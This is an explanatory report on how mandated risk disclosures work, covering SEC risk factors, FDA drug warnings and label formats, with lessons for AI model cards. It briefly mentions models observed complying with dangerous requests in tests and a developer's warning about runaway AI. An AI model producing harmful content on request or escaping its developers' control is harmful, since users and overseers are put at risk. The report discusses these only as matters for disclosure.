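The early evidence was fairly favourable to the rule. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) studied its first few years in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*. They counted risk-related words and sorted them by type, such as financial, legal or tax risk. Companies that faced greater risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the kinds of risk that affected them most, a pattern that copying from a standard list would not produce.

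Campbell and colleagues also built a model to predict how much each company would write about its risks, which explained about 80 percent of the variation in length. When a company wrote more than the model predicted, its share price tended to fall in the days around the filing. The gap between the prices that buyers offered and sellers asked also narrowed, after allowing for the company's higher perceived risk. Traders widen that gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do, so a narrower gap suggests that the disclosure left investors more equally informed.

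Kravet and Muslu (2013), in *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, counted sentences with risk-related words in the full text of about 28,000 annual reports from 1994 to 2007, most of which predate Item 1A. When a company added such sentences, its share price became more volatile and investors traded more shares around and after the filing. Analysts' forecast revisions also varied more. These effects were weaker when the increase was specific to one company than when it was shared across its industry.

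Kravet and Muslu counted sentences without measuring their content, and a company can write more than its competitors by adding generic warnings. That may explain the last result, which seems odd because text that sets a company apart ought to be the most useful.

Hope and colleagues measured the content of risk factors more directly, by counting names, dates and amounts. They found that the market reacted more strongly to an annual report when its risk factors were more specific, after allowing for many other differences between companies. Analysts also assessed a company's underlying risk better when its disclosures were more specific. Together with Kravet and Muslu's result, these findings suggest that a count of risk sentences is a poor measure of what a reader can learn.

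The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the company itself. A business with one dominant supplier has a specific fact to disclose, and investors may be reacting to that kind of business rather than to the wording. The annual report also contains a lot of other news that could affect their reaction.

Changes in wording may be more informative than the wording itself. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared each company's reports with its earlier ones and tested an investment strategy based on the differences:

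1. Measure how similar each new report is to the company's previous one.
2. Buy shares in companies whose reports changed least.
3. Sell short the shares of companies whose reports changed most, which means betting that their prices will fall.
4. Calculate the return beyond what general market movements would explain.

When Cohen and colleagues looked only at the risk factors, this strategy earned up to 1.88 percent a month, or more than 22 percent a year. Changes in the risk factors predicted returns better than changes in the section where managers discuss the year's results. Changes in the wording of the annual report as a whole also predicted bankruptcies and lower profits. Companies evidently tend to change the text only when something has gone wrong.

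Cohen and colleagues found no price reaction when the companies filed these reports. The losses came later, as the bad news emerged in other ways. Professional investors had a strong financial reason to read these public filings, but most apparently missed the information, which they could have found with ordinary document-comparison software.

This seems to conflict with Campbell and colleagues' finding that prices fall immediately. However, Campbell and colleagues measured unexpected amounts of risk text, while Cohen and colleagues measured any change in wording. A sudden increase in a section's length is easier to notice than a few altered sentences in a long section. The 22 percent figure is the best result among several versions of the strategy, and trading costs would reduce it.

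### How the sections changed over time

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) tracked annual reports from 1996 to 2013 in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Reports also became less specific and contained more boilerplate, more text repeated from the previous year and more text repeated within the same report.

They then used software to sort the text into 150 topics. Three topics accounted for almost all the growth: risk factors, the valuation of assets at market prices, and companies' internal financial controls. New rules on all three had come into force during the period. The mandate for risk factors therefore produced more text about risk, but it also contributed to the rise in repetition and the fall in specificity.

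*Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) examined whether investors still respond to new information in these longer sections, concentrating on warnings that a company might have trouble raising money. Investors reacted to unexpected warnings before and during the 2008 financial crisis, but much less afterwards. The warnings also became less reliable signs that a company was short of funds. Beatty and colleagues attribute the decline to companies listing immaterial risks.

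This may explain why the early studies were more encouraging. Campbell and colleagues examined a section that companies had just written for the first time. A few years later, companies had kept much of that text and were adding more each year. The crisis could also have changed how investors react to warnings about funding, so the decline may not apply equally to other risks.

### Why companies keep writing boilerplate

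Listing too many risks does a company little harm, but omitting one may do a lot, because shareholders can sue if the share price falls and argue that the company hid the danger. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects forecasts that later prove wrong if the company accompanied them with "meaningful cautionary statements". Courts had already developed a similar defence, called the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. A risk factor that mentions the problem helps the company with either defence.

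Lawyers openly describe risk factors as legal protection for companies. In Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, Eric Juergens of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton compares them to "a free insurance policy". White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* tells companies that well-drafted risk factors are crucial to defending against fraud claims, and advises them to tailor the text to their own circumstances.

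*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that longer and more generic risk sections were less likely to be judged inadequate, based on judges' decisions in shareholder lawsuits and criticism from SEC staff. The word "meaningful" in the law should make tailored text safer than generic text, but a long list is more likely to include whatever later goes wrong. That probably helps in court even if no investor could have picked out that entry beforehand.

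The study covers only disclosures that a judge or the SEC reviewed, and companies with long sections may also have better lawyers. But a company's lawyers can see the same pattern of decisions and would have reason to advise writing more, even if the length itself did not persuade the judge.

Exempt companies also suggest that liability matters more than the disclosure rule. Many smaller companies include risk factors even though they don't have to, because the text may help them in litigation, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026).

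Liability can improve disclosure as well. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) compared risk factors in annual reports before and after the 2005 mandate. While these disclosures were voluntary, companies that were more likely to be sued disclosed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. After the mandate, companies less likely to be sued improved and the gap narrowed. But neither the threat of lawsuits nor the mandate gave companies much reason to leave anything out.

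A generic warning can create liability if the danger is already real. Shareholders sued Facebook over a risk factor that said people's data could be misused, alleging that the company already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Model cards often contain the same kind of warning. When an uploader has seen a model comply with dangerous requests in a test, writing that it "may" produce harmful content presents an observed result as only a possibility.

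Competition, as well as the risk of lawsuits, can lead companies to write vaguely. Hope and colleagues found that companies with more to lose from revealing information to competitors wrote less specific risk factors. The carmaker in the invented example might not want its competitors to know how much it depends on Corvane. It might also want to keep this from Corvane before they next negotiate a price.

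### What regulators' letters and the 2020 amendments changed

SEC staff review companies' reports and send comment letters with questions or requests for changes. When commenting on risk factors, they might ask a company to explain how a general risk applies to its own business. The SEC later publishes the letters and the replies, so other companies' lawyers can read them.

*The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) covers companies that had received no letter. These companies changed their next risk section more if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of their industry's leader, a close competitor or many companies in their industry. Their disclosures also became more specific to their own business after a letter to the industry leader. One letter can therefore influence many filings, which is useful to a regulator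 that can't question every company every year.

The evidence is observational, so a new danger in an industry could have prompted both the SEC's letters and the companies' revisions. The letters are also a weaker check on long, generic sections, which Cazier and colleagues found SEC staff were less likely to object to. Reviewers can notice a missing risk more easily than they can decide which of 60 risks a company should delete.

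The 2020 amendments tried to shorten risk factor sections by changing their format, but many large companies' sections grew. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (2021) covers 439 large companies that filed annual reports between November 2020 and May 2021, the first season under the new rule. Atkins, citing this study, says some companies may have cut their sections to under 15 pages, but many more kept the long version and added a summary.

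The amendments may not have caused that growth. The first filing season fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when almost every company had new risks to describe, and no companies stayed under the old rule for comparison. Still, requiring a summary was not enough to make most companies cut the full text, since adding a two-page summary is easier and legally safer than deciding what to remove.

The heading for generic risks had a similar limitation. *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) lists the risks that companies most often put under it in the rule's third year. Some, such as a volatile share price, apply to nearly every listed company. Others, including cybersecurity, litigation and climate change, affect companies very differently. A data breach, for example, would not do the same damage to a hospital chain as to a gravel quarry.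 The heading helps readers skip generic text, but it also lets companies list a serious risk without working out how it applies to them.

### Proposals in 2026

Atkins has suggested two further changes. First, the SEC or each company would publish a separate list of risks common to most businesses, such as natural disasters and changes in the law. The annual report could refer to the list and describe only the company's own risks. Second, a safe harbour would protect companies from some lawsuits over failing to mention widely publicized events that affect most businesses.

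He presents the choice as depending on what risk factors are for. A shared list makes sense if they are meant to inform investors, and a safe harbour makes sense if companies write them mainly as a legal defence. The evidence suggests that companies use them for both, so a shared list without legal protection might change little. Corporate Compliance Insights makes this criticism and adds that Atkins has not explained what a company must disclose when a common risk affects it in an unusual way. Jasmine Wang, an assistant professor of commerce at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg Government that disclosure and litigation reform have to go "hand-in-hand".

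The SEC has instead formally proposed exempting many more companies. Its May 2026 proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, was open for comment until July 20. Perry, Walsh and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* that about 81 percent of public companies would not have to include risk factors in annual or quarterly reports, though many of them are already exempt. The requirement would still apply to companies with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands, which account for about 93.5 percent of the value of all such shares.

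A newly listed company would also be exempt for its first five years, whatever its size. Its prospectus would still need risk factors, but its annual reports would not, so investors would lose the year-to-year comparison that Cohen and colleagues found informative. Some companies would probably keep writing risk factor sections for legal protection.

As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed changing Item 105, the risk-factor rule. Its latest disclosure proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), concerns executives' pay.

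### How companies describe the risks of AI

Disclosure of a new risk can spread quickly through annual reports, as it has with AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72 percent of the large US companies in that index disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Reputational damage was the most common concern.

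In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. Many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

Some of this growth must reflect real changes, since far more companies use AI than in 2020. But a bank, a retailer and an airline could all give the same warning that AI tools may produce inaccurate or biased answers and harm the company's reputation. Investors would learn more from knowing which decisions a company has handed to an AI system and how often staff have had to correct it.

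AI developers have more unusual risks to disclose. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public, it listed harm from runaway AI among the risks for investors, according to WGAU's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). Few companies could copy that warning, which was written for the prospectus of an initial public offering. The 1995 law's protection for forecasts does not cover such offerings, although the courts' older doctrine can still apply. Under the SEC's May proposal, Anthropic's annual reports would not need risk factors for five years after it went public.

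Risk factors and model cards also describe different kinds of harm. A risk factor concerns damage to the company and its shareholders. If a model gives patients dangerous advice, its developer could thoroughly disclose the financial risk from lawsuits and lost customers without publishing how often the model makes that mistake, which is what patients want to know.

### A disclosure that changed safety

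Most research on risk factors tests whether investors learn from them, not whether companies become safer. The clearest evidence on safety comes from a narrower US law, which since 2010 has required listed companies that own mines to include the mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records include the citations government inspectors issue when a mine breaks safety rules.

*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners had to make the disclosure with mines whose owners did not, before and after the rule. At the mines covered by the rule, citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the comparison mines. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9 percent, possibly because the mines were taking more time over safety.

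The government had already published the same records on a website, so the rule gave the public no new facts. But it put the records in a document that investors and senior managers read. Christensen and colleagues think greater awareness is a more likely explanation than stricter inspections.

The mine records differ from ordinary risk factors in ways that probably matter. They count past events, so a company can't fill them with things that might happen, and readers can compare companies. Government inspectors also produce much of the information, which makes it hard for a company to leave out an embarrassing result. The evidence comes from one study of one industry, and nobody has tested whether a similar rule would work for software.

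### What transfers to model cards

The main lesson for model cards is that requiring risk descriptions will probably produce text, but the text may become less useful as it accumulates. A rule that requires only a risk section gives uploaders no reason to prefer a test result to a general warning. Hugging Face could adapt Atkins's idea of a shared list by publishing the risks common to all language models once, on a separate page. Uploaders would not need to repeat them, so anything left in a card's risk section would have to concern that model, and it would be easier to notice when the section was empty.

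Comparing a fine-tuned model's card with its base model's could also help. This is usually more useful than comparing versions of the same card, because uploaders rarely revise them. Software could show which sentences about safety are new and which the uploader copied. Readers would then know that the copied text may describe another model, although new wording would not prove that anyone had run a test.

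The standard measure of specificity would need changes before it could be applied to model cards. The software that Hope and colleagues used recognizes percentages and sums of money but not plain counts, so it could miss a result such as "61 of 200 medical questions". It might not recognize the name of a base model either. An uploader could also raise the score by adding dates and company names that have nothing to do with safety.

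Public comments on the cards of the most popular base models might influence many other cards, as letters to industry leaders seem to influence other companies' filings. But companies that learn from another company's letter still describe their own business. An uploader who copies an improved base-model card could publish precise test results that are wrong for the fine-tuned model, and readers may trust those more than a vague warning.

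The evidence about investors is harder to apply to model cards. Professional analysts read company reports and their trades move the share price, so a small shareholder can benefit from a disclosure without reading it. A model on Hugging Face has no price that falls when an expert finds a problem. Each user has to read the card or rely on someone else to check the model, such as a company's security staff. Even professionals missed many of the changes that Cohen and colleagues found, so hobbyists probably won't notice similar details in a card.

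The other large difference is liability, because many uploaders are individuals with no lawyer, no shareholders and little expectation of being sued over a card. They have no legal reason to pad it with warnings, so any generic text comes mainly from templates, copying and a lack of test results. Protecting them from lawsuits would do little to make their cards more specific. Large AI developers are more like the companies in these studies because they have lawyers and can expect lawsuits. A rule that penalized them only for omitting risks could make their cards longer without making them more informative.

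## What happened to prescribing after drug warnings were required

Before a drug goes on sale in the US, a regulator compares the wording of its label with trial data. Neither risk factors nor model cards get this check. Researchers can also count prescriptions before and after a new drug warning. Strong warnings have often reduced prescribing, sometimes among patients the warnings did not apply to, but they have rarely led doctors to monitor patients more closely. Researchers disagree about whether patients became safer, especially after the antidepressant warnings of 2004 and 2007.

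### From drug trials to the label

A prescription drug's label is a long technical document for doctors and pharmacists. The manufacturer drafts it from its clinical trial results and submits it with its application to sell the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the data, negotiates the wording and approves the final text. Trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so the manufacturer has to update the label as new evidence arrives. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order safety changes.

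Drug labels present risks in three main sections, ordered by severity (Wu, Ingle and colleagues, 2019, *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA*). The most severe risks go in the boxed warning, a bordered panel that is the most prominent warning the FDA can require. Less severe risks go under "Warnings and Precautions", and the rest go under "Adverse Reactions".

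In 2006 the FDA issued a rule requiring a summary of about half a page, called Highlights, at the top of the label. It includes a short version of any boxed warning, the drug's main uses and doses, and a list of recent major changes. The rule covered new drugs and, in stages, those approved in the previous five years. Older drugs could keep the old format.

The review of trial data matters because a company's own account can be incomplete. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in depressed adolescents. The original journal article reported five suicidal events among the 93 patients who took paroxetine, mostly under the term "emotional lability". Experts working for the FDA later counted eight, and an independent team that obtained the individual case records counted ten.

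### Long lists of side effects

Labels can also contain too much information. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) used software to extract the side effects from all 5,602 labels on a federal website in December 2009. The average label listed 69.8 different side effects, according to Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*. The median was 49 and the maximum was 525. About one label in ten listed more than 150.

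Better Health's *CYA TMI?* gives a median of 79 side effects for the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs, whose lists doctors were most likely to need, and 47 for the others. More people take common drugs and report problems with them, so the extra entries are not necessarily false.

In 2006 the FDA also issued guidelines against "exhaustive lists of every reported adverse event, no matter how infrequent or minor". Duke and colleagues concluded that the guidelines did not appear to have reduced over-warning. This was an early test, since many of the labels were for older drugs that the new format did not cover.

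At a workshop summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Drug Labels* (2007), Leander Fontaine of the consultancy Pharmiceutics pointed out that doctors and patients may also misread terms such as "adverse event" and "adverse reaction". An adverse event is anything bad that happens while someone takes a drug, whereas an adverse reaction is something the drug probably caused.

Drug companies, like companies that file risk factors, face more legal risk from leaving out a warning than from adding one. When new evidence supports a stronger warning, a brand-name manufacturer can usually add it before the FDA approves the change. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a label did not protect a manufacturer from a lawsuit over an inadequate warning. The patient had lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug.

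The FDA can refuse warnings that the evidence does not support, which limits padding more than anything in the rules for risk factors does. Duke and colleagues did not test how much of the lists' length came from fear of lawsuits. Larger trials and better reporting after drugs go on sale would also make the lists longer.

### Which advice doctors followed

The broadest evidence on what warnings do comes from Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey (2012), in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*. They screened 1,432 records and found 49 studies of FDA warnings, covering 16 drugs or classes of drugs. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants. In slides about the review, Dusetzina (2011) divided the warnings by what they asked doctors to do:

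| Advice to doctors | Typical response |
|---|---|
| Monitor patients more closely | Small, short-lived increases in monitoring, and often less use of the drug |
| Do not prescribe the drug with certain others | Gradual decline, often taking more than a year |
| Avoid the drug in one group of patients | Less use in that group, and often in other groups |
| Use the drug with general caution | Anything from a large fall to no change |

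Advice to monitor patients had the weakest results. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary of the review, gives the example of antipsychotics, which can raise cholesterol and cause diabetes. Advice to test patients for these problems had little or only temporary effect. Monitoring adds work at every visit, whereas a doctor can avoid a drug with a single decision.

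Many model cards also ask users to do extra work, such as testing a model before deployment, without specifying which test to run or what result would be unacceptable. Most doctors did not follow similar requests in drug warnings for long, even though they are trained professionals who can be sued for negligence. Hobbyists seem even less likely to do so.

Warnings worked better when they were specific and when doctors had another drug to prescribe. They changed treatment more for new patients than for people already taking the drug. Dusetzina also found that patients and doctors were largely unaware of the specific recommendations. This could help explain why use fell in the wrong groups, since people may have heard that a drug was dangerous without learning which patients were at risk.

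Most of the 49 studies measured prescriptions or medical visits, and only one used official records of births and deaths. The studies are therefore much better evidence about what doctors did than about whether patients benefited. Many studies of drug warnings compare drug use before and after the warning without allowing for existing trends. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* explains that such comparisons may overestimate the effect, and that studies with better designs tend to find smaller or mixed effects.

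Use of a drug can fall before an official warning, as happened with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in Canada. Its use peaked in May 2007, the month a medical journal published an analysis linking it to heart attacks, and had fallen substantially by October. The official Canadian warning came in November. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not establish whether the warning added anything to the decline. A simple comparison of the years before and after November would have made the warning appear responsible for the whole decline.

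### Warnings that changed use as intended

British warnings about antipsychotics for older people with dementia seem to have reduced prescribing. These drugs can calm agitated patients but increase their risk of stroke and death. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* tracked prescribing in Scotland from 2001 to 2011, which included warnings in 2004 and 2009. Prescribing to people with dementia fell, and the evidence of an effect was much stronger for the 2004 warning. The two warnings differed markedly in design and in how regulators distributed them. The result fits the US finding that warnings have more effect when they give doctors specific instructions.

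An older American case has better evidence of a health benefit. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, describe how parents gave children much less aspirin after news reports linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. This helped eradicate the disease. The advice was simple, and parents could easily buy another fever medicine.

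A warning can also discourage people from using a drug that would have helped them. The FDA warned that varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, might cause serious psychiatric problems. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* reports that its use fell 38 percent in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and suggests that the decline may have harmed public health. In 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning after a large trial found that the risk was lower than the agency had feared.

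### Why the FDA warned about antidepressants

In 2003 British and American regulators became concerned about trials in which young people taking antidepressants had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than those taking a placebo. Because the trials had recorded these events inconsistently, the FDA asked a panel of suicide experts at Columbia University to reclassify the events without knowing which patients had taken the drug.

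Spielmans and colleagues report that across 23 trials, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high with an antidepressant as with a placebo (95 percent interval 1.14 to 2.77). The increase was unlikely to be due to chance, but its size was uncertain. Lu and colleagues cite a related FDA analysis in which the risk was 1.95 times as high.

The FDA published advisories in 2003 and 2004, and in October 2004 it required a boxed warning on all antidepressants. In the warning, the FDA reported that about 4 percent of young patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 percent on a placebo, and that none of the patients in the trials had died by suicide. The FDA told doctors to watch patients closely but did not tell them to stop prescribing. In 2007 it extended the warning to young adults and added that depression itself raises the risk of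 suicide.

The warning was unusually specific by the standards of company filings, but much of the detail was lost as news of it spread. One *New York Times* headline read "FDA links drugs to being suicidal". The confusion has lasted, and in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Pies and Dawson (2026) correct the US health secretary, who had told Congress that the boxed warning also covers homicidal behaviour.

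### How prescribing and poisonings changed

Lu and colleagues studied records from 11 US health plans covering about 7.5 million people. For each quarter from 2000 to 2010, they calculated the share of members who received an antidepressant and the share who needed hospital or emergency treatment for poisoning by a psychotropic drug (one that acts on the mind, such as a tranquillizer). They used these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts, which hospital records often miss.

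Their method, interrupted time series, uses the trend before an event to estimate what would have happened without it. In its basic form, the model is:

> rate = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × after + *d* × time since the warning

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the trend before the warning. The variable "after" is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards, so *c* measures any sudden jump or drop and *d* measures any change in the trend. The first two terms alone give the expected rate without a warning. Lu and colleagues also adjusted for the seasons and allowed the later trend to curve.

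They fitted the earlier trend to 15 quarters, left out five quarters during which the FDA was issuing its warnings, and compared the rest with the projection. Among adolescents, the trend implied that about 2.25 percent would receive an antidepressant in the last quarter of 2006. The estimated share was about 1.55 percent, which is 0.70 percentage points or 31 percent lower. The results for that quarter were:

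| Age group | Antidepressant use | Fall in percentage points | Psychotropic poisonings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | 0.70 | +21.7% (4.9 to 38.5) |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | 1.22 | +33.7% (26.9 to 40.4) |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | 1.62 | +5.2% (−6.5 to 16.9) |

The fall in antidepressant use among adults aged 30 to 64 is a clear case of spillover, since neither the 2004 warning nor the 2007 one concerned them. The fall was larger in percentage points than the one among adolescents, because many more adults took antidepressants. Extending the warning to young adults in 2007 produced no further sudden drop in any group.

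The increases in poisonings amounted to 77 extra cases among about 2.5 million young people, although they look large as percentages. Deaths by suicide did not change in any age group, although they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a small effect. Lu and colleagues suggest that some young people attempted suicide because their depression went untreated.

In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of the warnings and kept the 11 whose designs they considered least prone to bias. Multiple studies found less mental health care after the warnings, followed by more poisonings and suicide deaths. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, and it found no increase. HealthDay's *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?*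 reports that fewer than 5 percent of young patients received the recommended monitoring before and after the warning.

Soumerai wants the FDA to move the boxed warning into the label's routine warnings or remove it, according to Patient Care Online (2024). Soumerai, Lu and Jeanne Madden worked on both the review and the 2014 study, so the review is not an independent check on the study.

### Whether the warnings led to suicide attempts

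The main objection to the 2014 study is that many of the poisonings it counted may not have been suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues, relying on an earlier validation study, wrote that about 80 percent of such poisonings were suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues point out that this figure came from Canadian patients. Among the American patients in the validation study, it was 67 percent. Two of the researchers who conducted that study publicly criticized how Lu and colleagues used it, and cited five other sources of data that showed no increase in suicide attempts or suicides.

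Accidental overdoses could also have been rising for other reasons. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson told PsychiatryOnline (2014) that unintentional poisonings from stimulants had increased substantially, and that substance use might explain the trend.

Lu and colleagues' results for boys and girls are hard to reconcile with their explanation that untreated depression caused the extra poisonings. Antidepressant use fell more among adolescent girls (35 percent) than among boys (26 percent), so girls should have had the larger increase in poisonings if the explanation were right. Girls' poisonings rose by only 2 percent, which could easily be chance, while boys' roughly doubled. The numbers are small, and boys who lost treatment might have been more vulnerable, but the pattern does not support a simple link between lost prescriptions and suicide attempts.

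Two other objections from Spielmans and colleagues are less convincing. They describe the fall in use as trivial because it was under one percentage point, but so few adolescents took antidepressants that 0.70 points was nearly a third of expected use. They also argue that people with fewer prescriptions would have fewer drugs to overdose on, but the category includes tranquillizers and other drugs, which someone who never received an antidepressant could still take.

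Interrupted time series analysis also assumes that the old trend would have continued. Antidepressant use had been rising quickly, and if that growth was about to slow anyway, the study overstates the fall. Anything else that changed at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the warning, and drug companies were cutting their advertising of antidepressants in those years. Adults could not serve as a clean comparison group because their use fell as well. And because the data are rates for whole populations, they cannot show whether the young people who went without treatment were the ones who overdosed.

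The choice of dates can also matter. To test this, Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, had software search US suicide rates from 1981 to 2019 for the years in which the trend changed, without giving it the dates of the warnings. For adolescents, one method showed that the rate stopped falling and began to rise in 2007, when antidepressant use was also starting to rise again. Another method put the probability of a change between 2004 and 2005 below 10 percent. For young adults, the decline had ended by 2001, long before the warning for their age group.

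These results are evidence against a large effect on suicides, but a search across four decades of noisy yearly data could miss a small one. Plöderl and Hengartner acknowledge that they cannot rule out harm. The later rise in both prescriptions and suicides does not show that antidepressants caused the deaths, because this evidence has the same weakness as the evidence they criticize.

There is good evidence that the warnings and the publicity around them reduced antidepressant use, at least for several years. It is unclear whether this led to more suicide attempts or deaths. There is no good evidence that the warnings achieved their stated purpose of closer monitoring, though only one of the better studies measured monitoring.

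Some of the decline was temporary. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that use of SSRIs, the most common class of antidepressants, changed in the Netherlands and Britain during periods of heavy news coverage but still doubled between 2000 and 2010.

Regulators have not agreed on a response. On October 15, 2026, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new and updated safety information for patients taking antidepressants. Marshall (2026), in *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings*, reports that pharmacies could hand out a card about suicidal behaviour before manufacturers put it in medicine packs. Britain is making its warnings to patients more prominent two years after Soumerai and colleagues called on the FDA to reconsider its own.

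### Taking a boxed warning away

The FDA has recently begun to remove a boxed warning from many hormone treatments for menopause. The warning followed a large US trial, the Women's Health Initiative, which reported in 2002 that women taking a combination of two hormones had higher risks of breast cancer, stroke and heart disease. *Trends in menopausal hormone therapy use among postmenopausal women in South Korea* reports that prescribing fell immediately in several countries. The FDA added the boxed warning in 2003, so it cannot have caused the first part of the decline.

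The FDA put similar warnings on products that work differently, including pills, skin patches and low-dose vaginal creams. In *Advancing evidence-based regulation*, two research societies argue that the trial's results do not apply equally to all of them. The risk depends on a woman's age, when she starts treatment, and the dose and type of product. Two large studies, for instance, found no link between hormones absorbed through the skin and blood clots. The warning's statements came from real trial data, but they had become a kind of boilerplate, repeated on products that the trial had not tested.

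In November 2025 the FDA announced a wide review of these labels. It approved new ones for six products in February 2026 and for three patches on October 30, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). By then, 29 companies had proposed changes to their labels. The patches' boxed warnings no longer mention heart disease, breast cancer or dementia, but the labels still warn about heart disease and breast cancer elsewhere.

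Use seems to have risen quickly. The US health department said that demand for patches rose after the February changes and that manufacturers were making twice as many as a year earlier. By September, *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action* (Miller, 2026) was reporting shortages. But there is no comparison group, and the publicity may have affected use more than the labels, as it probably did in 2002. It is also too early to know whether women's health has improved.

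The FDA did not convene a committee of outside experts before making the changes. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, warned that broad changes could make harms less visible to women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers. A label could address both concerns by stating which products and patients a risk applies to, but the label would be longer.

### Why a generic drug can copy its label

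A US generic drug must carry essentially the same label as the brand-name drug it copies. Its manufacturer does not have to repeat the original trials, but must show that the two products have the same active ingredient, strength and form, and that patients take them in the same way. It must also show that they are bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs about the same amount of the drug at about the same speed.

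To test this, researchers usually give volunteers both products at different times and measure the drug in their blood. They then divide the average level for the generic by the average level for the brand. The usual standard is:

> 0.80 ≤ 90% confidence interval for (generic ÷ brand) ≤ 1.25

The whole interval has to fit between the limits, so a generic with an average ratio of 0.82 would normally fail. Once a generic passes, there is good reason to think the brand's trial results apply to it too. Its label can differ from the brand's in small ways, such as naming a different manufacturer or leaving out a use that is still under patent.

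When an uploader copies a base model's card, nobody has shown that the uploaded model is equivalent to the base model. Fine-tuning can shift safety results in either direction, so a fine-tuned model is more like a drug with an altered active ingredient. A quantized copy is closer to a generic drug because its maker is trying to preserve the model's behaviour, but the uploader would still need to compare it with the base model.

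Generic manufacturers also have to update their labels when the brand's label changes. They generally cannot strengthen a warning on their own, and in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Supreme Court ruled that patients therefore could not sue them under state law for failing to do so. This leaves the brand's manufacturer and the FDA responsible for keeping the wording accurate. On Hugging Face, a developer who corrects a base model's card cannot update the copies, and the uploaders who made them may never learn of the correction.

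## What randomised trials show about label formats

In randomised trials, people understood drug information better when they read it in a short table of numbers. In the best comparison, the gain over the same facts in prose was about ten percentage points. There is much less evidence that a clearer format changes which treatment people choose, and hardly any on what they do afterwards.

### The Drug Facts Box

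Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, medical researchers at Dartmouth College, designed the Drug Facts Box, a one-page summary of a drug's benefits and side effects for one medical use. They did so because the usual sources seldom showed how well a drug worked. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) report that only 13 percent of the drug advertisements they examined in popular magazines gave any data on benefits. Even the FDA-approved label for doctors could lack such data. The label for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors can add to an antidepressant, had only a statement that the drug was "superior to placebo" at reducing average depression scores.

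The figures in a box come mainly from the reports FDA reviewers write before approving a drug. The FDA publishes these reports, but they are typically hundreds of pages long and poorly organized.

The main part of the box is a table with one column for people who took the drug and one for people who did not. Here is a small example for an invented migraine drug, Tessoril:

| Over 12 weeks | With placebo | With Tessoril |
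|---|---|---|
| *Benefit* | | |
| Number of migraines fell by at least half | 20% | 32% |
| *Side effects* | | |
| Nausea | 9% | 15% |
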